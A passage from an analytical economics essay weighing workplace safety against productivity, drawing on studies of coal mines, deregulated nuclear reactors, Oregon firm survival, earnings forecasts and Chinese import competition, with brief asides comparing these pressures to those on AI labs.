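The calculation also understates the value of safety because it leaves out every mine that had a disaster. Owners took on a $4.84 cost to avert $1.93 of harm, with no inspector forcing them to, which makes little sense unless they expected to pay for more than all of the harm. They may have been trying to prevent the next disaster. The excluded mines accounted for 68 of the 295 deaths in underground coal from 2000 to 2014. Spread over the roughly 1.1 billion hours that miners worked in the sample, 68 deaths at $6.5 million each come to about $0.41 per hour. Preventing every disaster would therefore raise the benefits to $2.34, still less than half of the cost. But avoiding a disaster is worth much more than $0.41 per hour to an owner who might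 lose the mine or go to prison.

### Five disasters and one set of rules

The study has thousands of quarterly records but only five disasters, two of them in West Virginia. Anything else that changed in a state at about the time of a disaster, such as a new state mining law, could look like an effect of the disaster. Mines in the same state also tend to have good and bad years together, so the paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow for a result based on five events.

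The result also changed between versions. The first version, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015), included surface mines. It found a 7% drop in productivity (p = 0.099), but there had been dips of a similar size before the disasters. It also found that the number of managers rose by 11%. It makes sense to study only underground mines, since surface mines rarely explode or collapse, but the stronger result appeared only after the researchers revised their sample and methods.

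*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (Li, 2022) supports the same conclusion. A 2006 law let MSHA fine a mine up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation. Li found that after a mine received such a citation, injuries fell by 20% and output per miner by 6%. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. This evidence doesn't depend on five disasters. However, inspectors issue these citations when a mine has been unusually reckless, and a mine that had been skipping precautions to dig faster might have slowed down even without a citation.

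Some safety gains in coal mining don't reduce output. After a single miner died at a mine, MSHA inspected that mine 31% more often over the next year, and minor accidents were 14% lower in the second year. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no loss of productivity at these mines, and if anything their estimates lean slightly towards a gain. Perhaps inspectors pointed out hazards that were cheap to fix, as OSHA's inspectors seem to have done at some of the factories it fined.

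The ratio of 2.51 is also a marginal cost for mines that already had four inspections a year and faced fines of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars per violation. By 2013 the death rate among American coal miners was about 4% of its 1900 level. We can't tell from the study whether the measures behind that decline were worth their cost. A mine with few safeguards could probably improve safety further at a much lower cost.

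### Mines that pass to stock-market owners

A change of owner can push a mine in the opposite direction. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed 4,257 American surface and underground coal mines from 1985 to 2018 and examined what happened when a mine passed from private owners to a public company, one whose shares trade on a stock market. Usually a public company bought the mine or its owner, but sometimes the owner listed its own shares. The study compared each mine with itself under different owners, so the geology and the type of mine stayed the same.

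Under public ownership, tons per hour rose by 13.2%, but violations that MSHA inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%. Inspectors also grade how badly each violation could hurt someone, and the increase was largest among those that could do the most serious harm. Violations graded as more likely to cause an accident showed no clear change. The new owners seem to have been less careful about rare, severe hazards than about those that would probably hurt someone soon.

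Deaths also rose, by an estimated 0.097 per mine per year, compared with an average of 0.022 across all mines. An increase is believable, but this estimate is too large. Mines under public ownership averaged only 0.044 deaths a year, so a typical one can't have had an increase of 0.097. Because deaths are rare, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.18.

The extra violations and the extra coal tended to come from the same mines. Public ownership raised low-probability violations by 136% in the third of mines with the largest productivity gains over their lifetimes, compared with a statistically insignificant increase of about 9% in the rest. That pattern is hard to explain if public companies were simply better at running mines.

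Gilje and Wittry checked the two years before each change of ownership and found no sign that public companies had picked mines that were already becoming more dangerous and productive. A company may still buy a mine because it sees a way to work it harder, and a public buyer without such a plan might not have had the same effect.

When the local price of coal was falling, public ownership was associated with about 14% more tons per hour and more than twice as many low-probability violations. When the price was rising, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. This may be because scattered shareholders find it harder than a private owner who runs the mine to tell whether a bad year is due to coal prices or bad management. A manager who fears for his job therefore has a strong reason to keep output up. AI labs that raise money from public shareholders may face similar pressure.

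Local ties may also matter, because the effects were much stronger at mines within 105 miles of the owner's headquarters. Private owners who live near their miners may accept lower output to keep them safe, while a public company's shareholders mostly live elsewhere.

### Why rare accidents are the easiest to ignore

In a hypothetical mine, one hazard has a 50% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $200,000, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that costs $10 million. Both have an expected cost of $100,000 a year, so a company that planned far enough ahead would treat them alike. But a manager who stays for five years has a 97% chance of seeing the first accident and only a 5% chance of seeing the second. If he skips the precautions against the second, he will probably get five years of extra output and leave before that accident happens.

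Shareholders can't easily correct the manager. They see the mine's output every quarter, but they see a rare risk only when it turns into an accident, and by then they care a great deal. Gilje and Wittry studied 215 fatal accidents at public companies and found that ten days after the accident, the company's shares had fallen by an average of 1.41% relative to the market, an average loss of $31.6 million. That is almost five times the $6.5 million value of a statistical life, perhaps because investors take a death as a sign of other hazards at the mine. So φ can be high after a miner dies but have little influence on the manager beforehand.

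They then multiply the $31.6 million by 0.097 extra deaths to get an expected cost of $3.06 million per mine per year. The extra coal is worth $3.19 million (710,268 tons × 13.2% × $34 a ton). They read too much into this near match when they conclude that public companies add risk until it stops being profitable. The $3.19 million is revenue before the cost of moving or processing the extra coal, and the 0.097 is the doubtful estimate for deaths. A near match in total costs and benefits would also leave the companies with almost no net gain, and so little reason to take the risk.

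A smaller test looked at whether owners respond to the chance of getting caught. MSHA occasionally moved or closed an inspection office, which left some mines at least 60 miles farther from their inspectors. Public companies' mines then had more violations and produced more coal per hour than private mines in the same position. Only a few mines were affected, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

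Rising prices can also threaten safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied American metal mines, where world markets set the price, and found that a 10% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to about 1.5% more injuries per worker and 1.3% more safety violations. In the profit model, a higher p means that a mine loses more revenue for each ton it gives up for safety. Injuries at a mine fell when the price rose for a different metal that its parent company dug at another mine. The parent then had more money to spend, but an hour of safety work at the first mine cost no more in lost revenue than before.

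This is compatible with the coal result because Charles and colleagues measured how all metal mines respond to prices, while the coal study compared public and private owners. Managers can neglect safety in a boom because output is so valuable, and in a slump because their jobs depend on output.

### Putting safety records in front of investors

If shareholders can't see a risk, a government can require companies to report it. Upper Big Branch had received more than 600 safety citations in the 18 months before it exploded, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. A senator from West Virginia then added a rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Public companies that own mines must now include their safety citations in their financial reports. They must also file a separate report whenever MSHA issues an "imminent danger" order, which signals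 an especially serious breach.

MSHA already published these records on its website, so the rule gave investors no new facts. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could therefore isolate the effect of putting known facts where investors would read them. It compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries and 0.9% lower productivity at mines covered by the rule.

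Investors reacted to the filings. The typical fall in the share price was 1.4 percentage points larger when a citation appeared in the company's own filing as well as on MSHA's website, and mutual funds sold more than twice as much of their holding after an imminent danger order. The rule raised φ without adding fines or inspections.

The output cost of these injury reductions varied widely:

| Study | What changed | Injuries | Productivity |
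|---|---|---|---|
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Disaster in the same state | −18% | −11% |
| Li | Flagrant violation at the mine | −20% | −6% |
| Christensen and colleagues | Safety records in financial reports | −13% | −0.9% |

The studies count injuries differently and cover different mines, but those differences probably don't fully explain a gap this wide. A company that wants a better record for its next report can start with the cheapest repairs, while an owner reacting to an explosion at a neighbouring mine may try everything at once, including measures against rare accidents that would never show up in an injury count.

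Even the disclosure rule cost about $0.36 per hour worked, if the 0.9% loss of productivity is valued at $40 an hour. With the accident rate and values from the disaster study, 13% fewer minor accidents are worth about $0.18 per hour. The benefits would match the cost if the rule also reduced deaths by roughly a tenth. The rule can only work on hazards that inspectors have already found, because companies can't report a danger that nobody has recognised.

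## Nuclear reactors sold to competitive owners

Coal mines that passed to public companies produced more coal but had more safety violations. Around 2000, nearly half of America's nuclear reactors also passed to owners with a stronger interest in profit. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) estimates that this raised their output by about 10%, worth $2.5 billion a year. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) finds that safety improved too. If both results hold, competition made the reactors more productive and safer.

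Until the end of 1998, utilities with regulated prices owned every reactor in the country. State regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's running costs plus a return on its investments. When a reactor broke down, the utility ran a more expensive coal or gas plant instead, and customers paid the difference. A regulator could refuse to let a utility pass on the cost of a badly run reactor but rarely did, partly because nobody wanted to seem to discourage utilities from shutting down reactors for safety reasons.

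Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and between 1999 and 2007 utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent producers, which sell their power at wholesale market prices. The states deregulated prices, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, still oversaw every reactor.

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected better management. A study of American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. The comparison with airlines is limited, though, because a plane crash can't contaminate a region the way a reactor accident can.

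### What a day offline costs

A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power produces 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a day offline loses the owner 1,000 × 24 × $50 = $1.2 million in revenue. The owner still pays the staff and saves little besides fuel, which costs about $7 per megawatt-hour, or $168,000 a day. Each day offline therefore reduces profit by a little over $1 million.

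Suppose a new pump costs $2 million and prevents one day of unplanned outage a year for five years. An independent producer would earn about $5.2 million from the extra electricity, so it would buy the pump even if it cared nothing about safety. A regulated utility would have much less reason to buy it, because its customers would pay for the replacement electricity during an outage. In the profit model, the pump adds the same output, Δy, before and after the reactor's sale, but after the sale the owner receives p·Δy.

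The same pump probably makes the reactor safer, because equipment failures can start accidents and an emergency shutdown puts great stress on the plant. The NRC can make neglect even more expensive. After it tightened its oversight in the mid-1990s, inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors, and ten reactors were offline for a year or more between 1996 and 1998. A year offline would cost the owner in the example about $377 million.

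Miners have to stop digging coal to prop up the roof. Reactor maintenance also takes workers and sometimes requires a shutdown, but skipping it can lead to a failed pump, which may stop the reactor from producing any power.

### More electricity, with fewer staff

In the 2011 version of the output study, Davis and Wolfram followed the 103 reactors month by month from 1970 to 2009, measuring output as a percentage of what each reactor would produce if it always ran at its design capacity. After the sales, this figure rose by about 10 percentage points more at the sold reactors than at those that utilities kept.

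Most of the extra electricity came from running reactors on more days. Time offline fell by about a third, which gave each sold reactor 13 or 14 more days of operation a year. Sold and unsold reactors both averaged 98% of their maximum power while running. The new owners may also have been more likely to get permission to raise that maximum, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.09).

Those two changes add up to only 5 or 6 percentage points. Davis and Wolfram explain that the daily records used to measure them start in 1999, while the 10-point estimate also uses data from the 1980s and 1990s, when the reactors that utilities later sold did worse than the rest. Seven of the ten reactors with very long outages in 1996–98 were later sold. Their recovery from a few bad years could be mistaken for an effect of the sale.

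When Davis and Wolfram exclude those outages, the gain is smaller but still large. They prefer to include them because a competitive owner would have tried harder to avoid them. That is plausible, but 10% is probably a high estimate of the gain.

The buyers had little chance to pick the most promising reactors. In almost every state, utilities sold all of their reactors or none, depending mostly on whether the state had opened its market. The estimate barely changes when reactors in the Northeast, which make up more than half of those sold, are excluded. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019) also found the gain in data covering more years.

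The sales put more reactors under the same operators, which might have raised output for reasons unrelated to competition. FirstEnergy, for example, held a call every morning with its plants to discuss potential problems. But each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with only about half a percentage point more output, too little to explain most of the gain.

The new owners appear to have cut staff as well. At the six sold plants with usable records, average employment fell by 18%, compared with 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few to establish a general pattern, but people had worried that cuts like these would make plants less safe.

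### Did safety improve?

Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences. She took the change at the sold reactors and subtracted the change at the unsold ones, so that any trend affecting the whole industry cancelled out. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman lists four measures:

- "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
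- the more serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- the radiation that workers received

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors ran for more hours and so had more time for something to go wrong. She describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare, but says the results hold up under several versions of the analysis.

Automatic emergency shutdowns are an example of how noisy the data are. Reactors averaged 0.73 shutdowns a year, so 48 reactors would have about 35. Davis and Wolfram estimate that selling a reactor reduced its shutdowns by 30%, which is ten or eleven fewer a year across all 48. The p-value of 0.09 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 65% to a rise of about 5%. This is good evidence against a large increase in shutdowns but only weak evidence of a decrease.

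Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed even this weak evidence. They repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was not significant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same journal.

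The first two full years after the last of the 48 sales were 2008 and 2009, so a real benefit might not have shown until then. With events this rare, two good years could also be luck. A result that depends on those two years is too fragile to establish that competition made reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai did not report that the sales made safety worse, and their replication covers initiating events, not fires, enforcement actions or radiation. The most cautious reading is that the reactors produced much more electricity with no measurable loss of everyday safety.

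That still counts against a strict trade-off. It probably also means the utilities had a lot of slack. By the 2000s, reactors were averaging 92% of their design output, up from 61% in the 1970s, so later owners have much less room for such gains.

The $1.2 million a day could also tempt an owner to take risks. A manager who sees an odd reading might keep the reactor running until the next planned stop, and the record would show one fewer shutdown. Fires and enforcement actions help check for this, since an owner who often ignored warnings would probably have more of both.

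### A meltdown is different

Neither study could have detected a change in the risk of a meltdown. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that the NRC put that risk at about 0.03% per reactor per year in the mid-1980s. At that rate, 48 reactors have an 87% chance of running for ten years without a meltdown. If the sales had doubled the risk, the chance would still be 75%.

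Hausman acknowledges this and assumes that the everyday measures rise and fall with the risk of disaster. Poor maintenance could well increase both. Other dangers, such as a sea wall too low for a rare tsunami, do not affect the everyday measures. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) reports that nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe.

The owner's incentives are also weaker for a meltdown, because the law caps what it must pay to the public. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how it now works for reactors of at least 100 megawatts:

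| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurance, which costs about $1.5 million a year |
| Next $15.8 billion or so | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $165.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides |

Owners can also spread out their payments because the law limits the basic charge to $24.7 million per reactor per year. Smaller reactors are exempt from the shared charge, and their total liability is capped at $560 million.

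Supporters of the Act say it gets money to victims quickly and reliably, and owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Critics call it a subsidy. The industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors.

If one reactor melted down and did $90 billion of damage to the public, a company with a single reactor would pay $166 million, or about 0.2% of the damage. A company with 17 reactors, the most any operator had in Davis and Wolfram's data, would pay $2.8 billion, or 3%. All the owners and the site's insurer together would cover about 18%. The Congressional Research Service gives roughly the same damage figure for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, though Fukushima involved three reactors, for which the American cap would be $47.8 billion.

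The owner would lose its reactor too. At 90% of full output, the reactor in the earlier example earns about $340 million a year after fuel costs. Twenty more years of those earnings are worth about $4.2 billion today at a 5% discount rate, before deducting staff and upkeep. Even so, the owner of a single reactor would bear less than 5% of the total loss.

The owner's share of the losses, φ, can be much larger in a smaller accident. The owner lost more than the public did in the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while Dubin and Rothwell put the cost of the cleanup at $1 billion.

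This can change which safety measures an owner wants. Dubin and Rothwell consider a safety system that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. If an accident would cause $94 billion in total losses, including the reactor, the system is worth about $2.8 million a year to society but only about $130,000 to the owner. If the system cost $1 million a year and did nothing to prevent ordinary shutdowns, the owner would have no financial reason to install it.

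Raising the charge that reactor owners share after an accident may not improve safety much, because careful owners pay as much as careless ones. In 1987 the charge was at most $5 million per reactor. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, an average owner waits 3.81 years before installing the safety system. Raising the charge to $65 million shortens the wait only to 3.58 years, but a 30% discount for owners that install the system shortens it to 1.65 years. These times depend on guesses about costs and risks. The current charge is far higher than $65 million, but it is the same for every large reactor.

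Even without the cap, a bankrupt owner could not pay in full. Ramseyer argues in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* that Tokyo Electric built the Fukushima reactors as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. He says that massive earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century. The company's motive is hard to prove, but the Japanese government did have to provide money after the accident.

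Hausman says strict safety regulation will always be necessary because owners bear so little of the harm from a meltdown. Her explanation for the everyday improvements also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and she warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. Current changes to the NRC aim to make it faster and more efficient, but the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that they must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

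Hausman also worries about plants that are about to close. The $2 million pump takes about two years to pay for itself, so an owner that plans to shut the reactor next year would save money by keeping the old pump.

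## Company survival, earnings targets and import competition

A reactor owner that plans to close soon has less reason to invest in safety. Spending on safety could also affect how long a firm lasts. If that spending raises profits, careful employers should outlast careless ones, and competition would gradually make work safer even without regulators. But if safety costs a firm more than it returns, competition would tend to drive out the careful employers.

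### Injury claims and survival in Oregon

The largest study of this question, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), found that employers who were careless about worker safety survived longer. The study followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and counted an organisation as surviving for as long as it kept operating, even under a new owner.

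The researchers measured safety by disabling claims, meaning compensation claims for injuries that keep someone off work for at least three days or will probably disable them permanently. They also used the cost of the claims, which rises with the frequency and severity of injuries. Employers can hide a cut finger more easily than a broken leg, so counting only serious injuries makes under-reporting less of a problem.

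Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to the Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. The 56% figure is the largest difference, not the typical one. Most of the research team had expected the opposite, on the theory that safe workplaces attract and keep better workers.

Organisations with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims than if they had none. For those with fewer than 30 employees, claims brought little or no survival benefit. High claim costs tended to shorten the survival of organisations that were young, small or growing quickly.

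A small firm has more to lose from an injury. A firm with ten workers loses a tenth of its workforce when one is hurt, while a firm with 500 can usually move someone from another shift. The researchers conclude that small and young firms have a stronger incentive to protect workers but less money to do it with. Large, established firms could afford the precautions, but they can also afford to pay the claims, so they save more by not taking them.

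Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, suggests a possible explanation in *Safe work protocols can increase the likelihood the business will fail* (2020). As a firm takes on more work with less spare capacity, both its productivity and its risk of accidents rise. But the Oregon data could not show whether this was the reason.

For the larger organisations, the advantage lasted until claims reached just over $9 million a quarter. At a firm with 200 employees, that would be $180,000 per worker per year. Hardly any firm could have claims near that level, so the figure is probably the point where a fitted curve turns down. It doesn't show how much injury a business can profitably tolerate.

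### More years and more work mean more claims

A firm that stays open longer has more time for someone to get hurt. Suppose that each year one firm in ten closes and one in twenty has its first claim, and that neither event affects the other. Firms then last ten years on average, but those that ever have a claim last 16.7 years and those that never have one last 6.7. The firms with claims last two and a half times as long, a much bigger gap than 56%, even though claims have no effect on survival in this example.

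The standard solution is to compare firms of the same age that are still open and test whether those with claims are less likely to close later. In the invented example, both groups would stay open another ten years on average, so the false effect would disappear.

Pagell and colleagues seem to have done something like this. They report both the odds and the length of survival, and their $9 million threshold applies to a single quarter, which suggests they tracked claims over time instead of sorting firms by whether they ever had one. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* also cites guides to survival models with variables that change over time, and to correcting for firms that had already survived for years before the records began. So a longer life alone probably doesn't explain the result.

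Busy firms are a harder problem, because a full order book keeps a firm alive but also means overtime, rushed work and new recruits. *No Pain, No Gain* (Hummels, Munch and Xiang, 2016) studied Danish firms whose exports rose for reasons outside their control. Their employees worked longer hours, took fewer sick days and had more injuries per hour worked. An Oregon firm in the same position would have had more claims and better prospects without cutting its safety budget.

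The Oregon researchers controlled for growth, turnover, output per worker, industry and calendar time, though they had only proxies for some of these. The controls help, but they also complicate Veltri's explanation. If careless firms survive because they are more productive, controlling for output per worker should remove much of their survival advantage. The rest must come from lower costs, or from busy periods that the proxies missed.

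A failing firm also tends to have less work. A factory that has lost its main customer might drop its night shift six months before it closes. With fewer people at the machines, it would have fewer injuries, so its last few quarters would look unusually safe. Comparing firms quarter by quarter can make this problem worse, because it links each closure to the slow months just before it.

Financial trouble could have biased the Oregon study in the other direction. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise when a company has more debt or runs short of cash, and fall when cash comes in. If firms in financial trouble have more injuries, claims should be associated with shorter survival, but the Oregon study found the reverse. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises, which is hard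 to reconcile with the idea that large firms gain from injuries.

The random inspections in California are a fairer test. They reduced injuries, so if safety shortened the lives of firms, inspected firms should have closed more often than uninspected ones. They closed slightly less often, but there were only about 40 closures in total, so this is weak evidence against the Oregon result.

The Oregon study is good evidence that the market did not drive out employers whose workers got hurt, but much weaker evidence that a firm could survive longer by cutting safety. Rosbach (2020), in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, says the data allowed the researchers to refute the idea that improving safety improves profits. That goes too far, because the study measured claims and survival but did not directly measure profit or safety spending. The safety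 podcast *Ep. 121 Is safety good for business?* (Provan, 2024) more reasonably concluded that people should stop telling companies that safety is generally "good for business".

### Ontario's manufacturers

Mark Pagell, who led the Oregon study, had earlier led the survey of 198 Ontario manufacturers that found neither a trade-off nor a synergy. His team began with interviews at ten workplaces. The workplaces that were disciplined about how people did their jobs, involved employees and tried to prevent problems did well on both safety and operations. Those that focused on meeting daily production goals and reacted to problems as they came up did poorly or moderately on both.

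For the survey, the team scored each plant twice, once from the operations manager's answers about its practices and once from the safety manager's. The Institute for Work & Health compares the four possible combinations:

| Who gave the plant a high score | Operations | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers | Better | Fewer |
| Operations manager only | Better | More |
| Safety manager only | Worse | Fewer |
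| Neither | Worse | More |

Each result varied with the score given by the manager responsible for it. Adding good safety management to good operations management brought fewer injury claims and did not visibly improve or worsen cost, quality or delivery.

A small loss would have been hard to see, though. If the 198 plants had divided evenly, each group would have had about 50, and managers reported operational results by comparing their plant with competitors. A manager whose plant's costs rose by 2% because of safety would probably have given the same answers. Plants that had gone out of business could not be surveyed, so the results would have missed any firm that safety spending had helped to close.

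The two studies probably disagree because the Ontario survey measured how managers ran their plants, while the Oregon study counted the people who got hurt. Size doesn't explain the disagreement, because every Ontario plant had at least 100 full-time workers, the range where Oregon organisations with claims did best. The Oregon researchers accept that a few very well-run firms can be both safe and competitive, but say they are not the norm.

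### What Alcoa can show

Alcoa is the favourite example of a firm that achieved both safety and profit. It was struggling with both when Paul O'Neill set a zero-injury target for its 342 sites in 43 countries. Six years later, according to Michaels, sales were growing by 15% a year, revenues had tripled and earnings per share were more than seven times their earlier level. In 2000, when O'Neill retired, Alcoa was the best-performing company on the New York Stock Exchange.

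Growth of 15% a year for six years would make Alcoa's revenue 2.3 times as high. Tripling it in six years takes about 20% a year, so either growth had been faster earlier or the figures cover different periods. Revenue also depends on the price of aluminium and on any companies that Alcoa bought. Michaels gives no figure for Alcoa's injuries, which the target was supposed to reduce.

A target of zero can tempt managers to hide injuries instead of preventing them. O'Neill seems to have anticipated this. He had every injury reported directly to him, gave workers his phone number and publicly penalised managers who failed to report problems.

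Alcoa's example shows that a large industrial company can put safety first and still do extremely well, so safety doesn't always reduce output. But one example can't show how often this happens. Suppose 1,000 struggling companies adopt Alcoa's zero-injury target, and it has no effect on their profits. If 2% of them recover spectacularly anyway, business writers will have 20 success stories to tell and will forget the other 980 companies. Struggling companies also have more room to improve than well-run ones, so a firm that already controls its production tightly should expect less from the target than Alcoa got.

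Michaels also gives DuPont as an opposite example. The company was so good at safety that it sold advice on it to other firms, but it let its own programme deteriorate while investors were pressing it to cut costs and raise short-term profits. He presents this as a warning about the consequences of neglecting safety. But if the programme had clearly been raising profits each quarter, DuPont would have had little reason to cut it to please those investors.

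### Companies that just meet their earnings forecasts

Financial analysts publish forecasts of what listed companies will earn, and a company's share price usually falls if it misses its forecast. A manager who expects to fall slightly short may be able to meet the forecast by asking staff to work harder or by postponing maintenance and training. Companies that exactly meet or just beat the forecast are therefore the most likely to have done this.

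Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that narrowly met their earnings forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample covered 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces at 868 firms outside finance and regulated industries. The trade publication OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was hurt or fell ill each year at the companies that narrowly met their forecasts, against one in 27 at the others. In a company with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more cases a year. After allowing for other differences between firms, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was 5–15% higher at the companies that narrowly met their forecasts.

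This comparison avoids some of the problems in the Oregon study. Injuries were highest at companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts, where a little extra profit mattered most to the manager. If injuries rose with business, they should have been highest at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts, and if they rose with financial trouble, at companies that missed them.

This is still not an experiment. Some companies land just above the forecast through luck or creative accounting, which would dilute the measured effect, so injuries may have risen by more than 5–15% where managers did squeeze workers. But managers who squeeze workers to meet a forecast may also be careless about them in other ways, in which case the forecast did not cause all the extra injuries.

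The injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can easily postpone. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* (2017) quotes Ozel as saying there is "clearly an economic trade-off". That is true at least within the reporting period, but some of the injuries will raise insurance premiums later, and skipped maintenance may cause a machine to break down next year, so the company could easily lose money overall.

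The link was weaker in states where injuries raised a firm's compensation premiums more. That fits the profit model, in which bearing a larger share φ of the harm makes skimping on safety less attractive to a firm. The link was also weaker in heavily unionised industries and at firms with a lot of government contracts, which often come with safety requirements.

Investors' attention may sometimes benefit workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage. Those companies were also more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executive's contract. Analysts who know a company well may ask about its safety record, whereas their earnings forecasts only give managers a target to meet. Similarly, listed mine owners took more risks when coal prices fell, but their mines became safer once they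 had to include safety citations in their financial reports.

### Competition from Chinese imports

A firm that might soon close has less reason to worry about the later costs of an injury. Suppose an injury today will cost the firm $10,000 a year in higher premiums and lost productivity, for five years or until it closes. With a 5% chance of closing each year, the firm can expect to pay about $43,000. With a 40% chance, it can expect to pay about $14,000, two-thirds less for an equally severe injury.

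McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, built a model on this idea and tested it using the growth of Chinese imports into the United States from 1996 to 2007. In the model, managers divide limited time between making people work harder and keeping them safe. When cheap imports make closure more likely, managers shift time from safety to output, which raises both productivity and injuries.

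The data covered 172,188 manufacturing plants, which accounted for about 53% of American manufacturing employment. The researchers used hours worked to calculate injuries per 100 full-time workers, so that overtime alone would not raise the rate.

Comparing injuries with imports directly would be misleading, because imports also rise when American demand booms, and a boom can itself affect injuries. McManus and Schaur therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from China's rising productivity and falling trade costs. They also used a change in American trade policy. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low. It then made the low rates permanent, which removed the threat of an increase that averaged about 31 percentage points. The threatened increase was much larger for some products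 than for others, so some industries suddenly faced far more competition.

In a 2014 working paper, McManus and Schaur estimate that the average growth in Chinese imports over five years raised injury rates by about 13% at the smallest tenth of plants and about 10% at the median plant. They found no significant effect at the largest plants. The tariff change alone raised injury rates by about 6% at the smallest plants. Across manufacturing, they estimate that Chinese competition caused between 62,000 and 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, about 7% of the total.

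At the smallest plants, this came to about one extra case a year per 100 workers. Other studies value a workplace injury at 75% to 200% of the worker's annual income, so one extra case per 100 workers is like a pay cut of about 1–2% for everyone at the plant.

The model predicts that the plants gained productivity in exchange, but the study doesn't show this, because its data didn't include output or sales. McManus and Schaur cite European research in which firms facing Chinese competition became more productive, but those firms also invested in new technology, which may explain the gain without any cut in safety. Even the "smallest" plants had at least 40 employees for most of the period, because the survey left out any with fewer, so the study provides little evidence about the workshops that Oregon's claims data covered.

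Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found that industries with more import competition had lower injury rates. This looks like the opposite result, but those industries also had a larger share of safe jobs, which suggests that the dangerous work had moved abroad.

Both findings can be true. An industry might have 100 dangerous jobs, where 10% of workers get hurt each year, and 100 safe ones, where 2% do. If imports eliminate half of the dangerous jobs, and the managers of the remaining 50 cut corners until 11% of those workers get hurt, the industry's injury rate falls from 6% to 5% even though the people still doing dangerous work are more likely to get hurt.

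Other research supports the link between competition and carelessness. Islam, Loriot and Rahman, in *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, found more safety violations and higher penalties at firms under strong competition, and cuts in import tariffs made the violations worse. Temple University (2025) summarises research in which Chinese imports raised injuries less at firms with distinctive products, strong unions or few domestic competitors. A firm whose customers can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere can pass on some of the cost of safety. Leike worried that AI labs' business customers can switch models easily, which would leave the labs less able to do this.

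A firm can also respond to cheap imports by becoming both safer and more efficient. Most American toy companies moved their production to Asia, but Hasbro kept a factory in Massachusetts, where managers and workers look for hazards together under a voluntary OSHA programme. Michaels says executives told him that the programme was a key reason for staying. In 2017, Hasbro decided it would be cost-effective to bring Play-Doh production back from Asia to the same plant. Like Alcoa, this is a single success chosen by an advocate, and his account would miss any toy factories that tried the same approach and still closed.

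## Amazon warehouses: work speed and injuries

Amazon tracks its warehouse workers closely enough to know how fast someone was working on the day they got hurt. Economists who study a firm from outside rarely have this information, though they can count its injury claims or the imports it competes with. In 2020, a team inside Amazon used the company's tracking records to study what was causing injuries.

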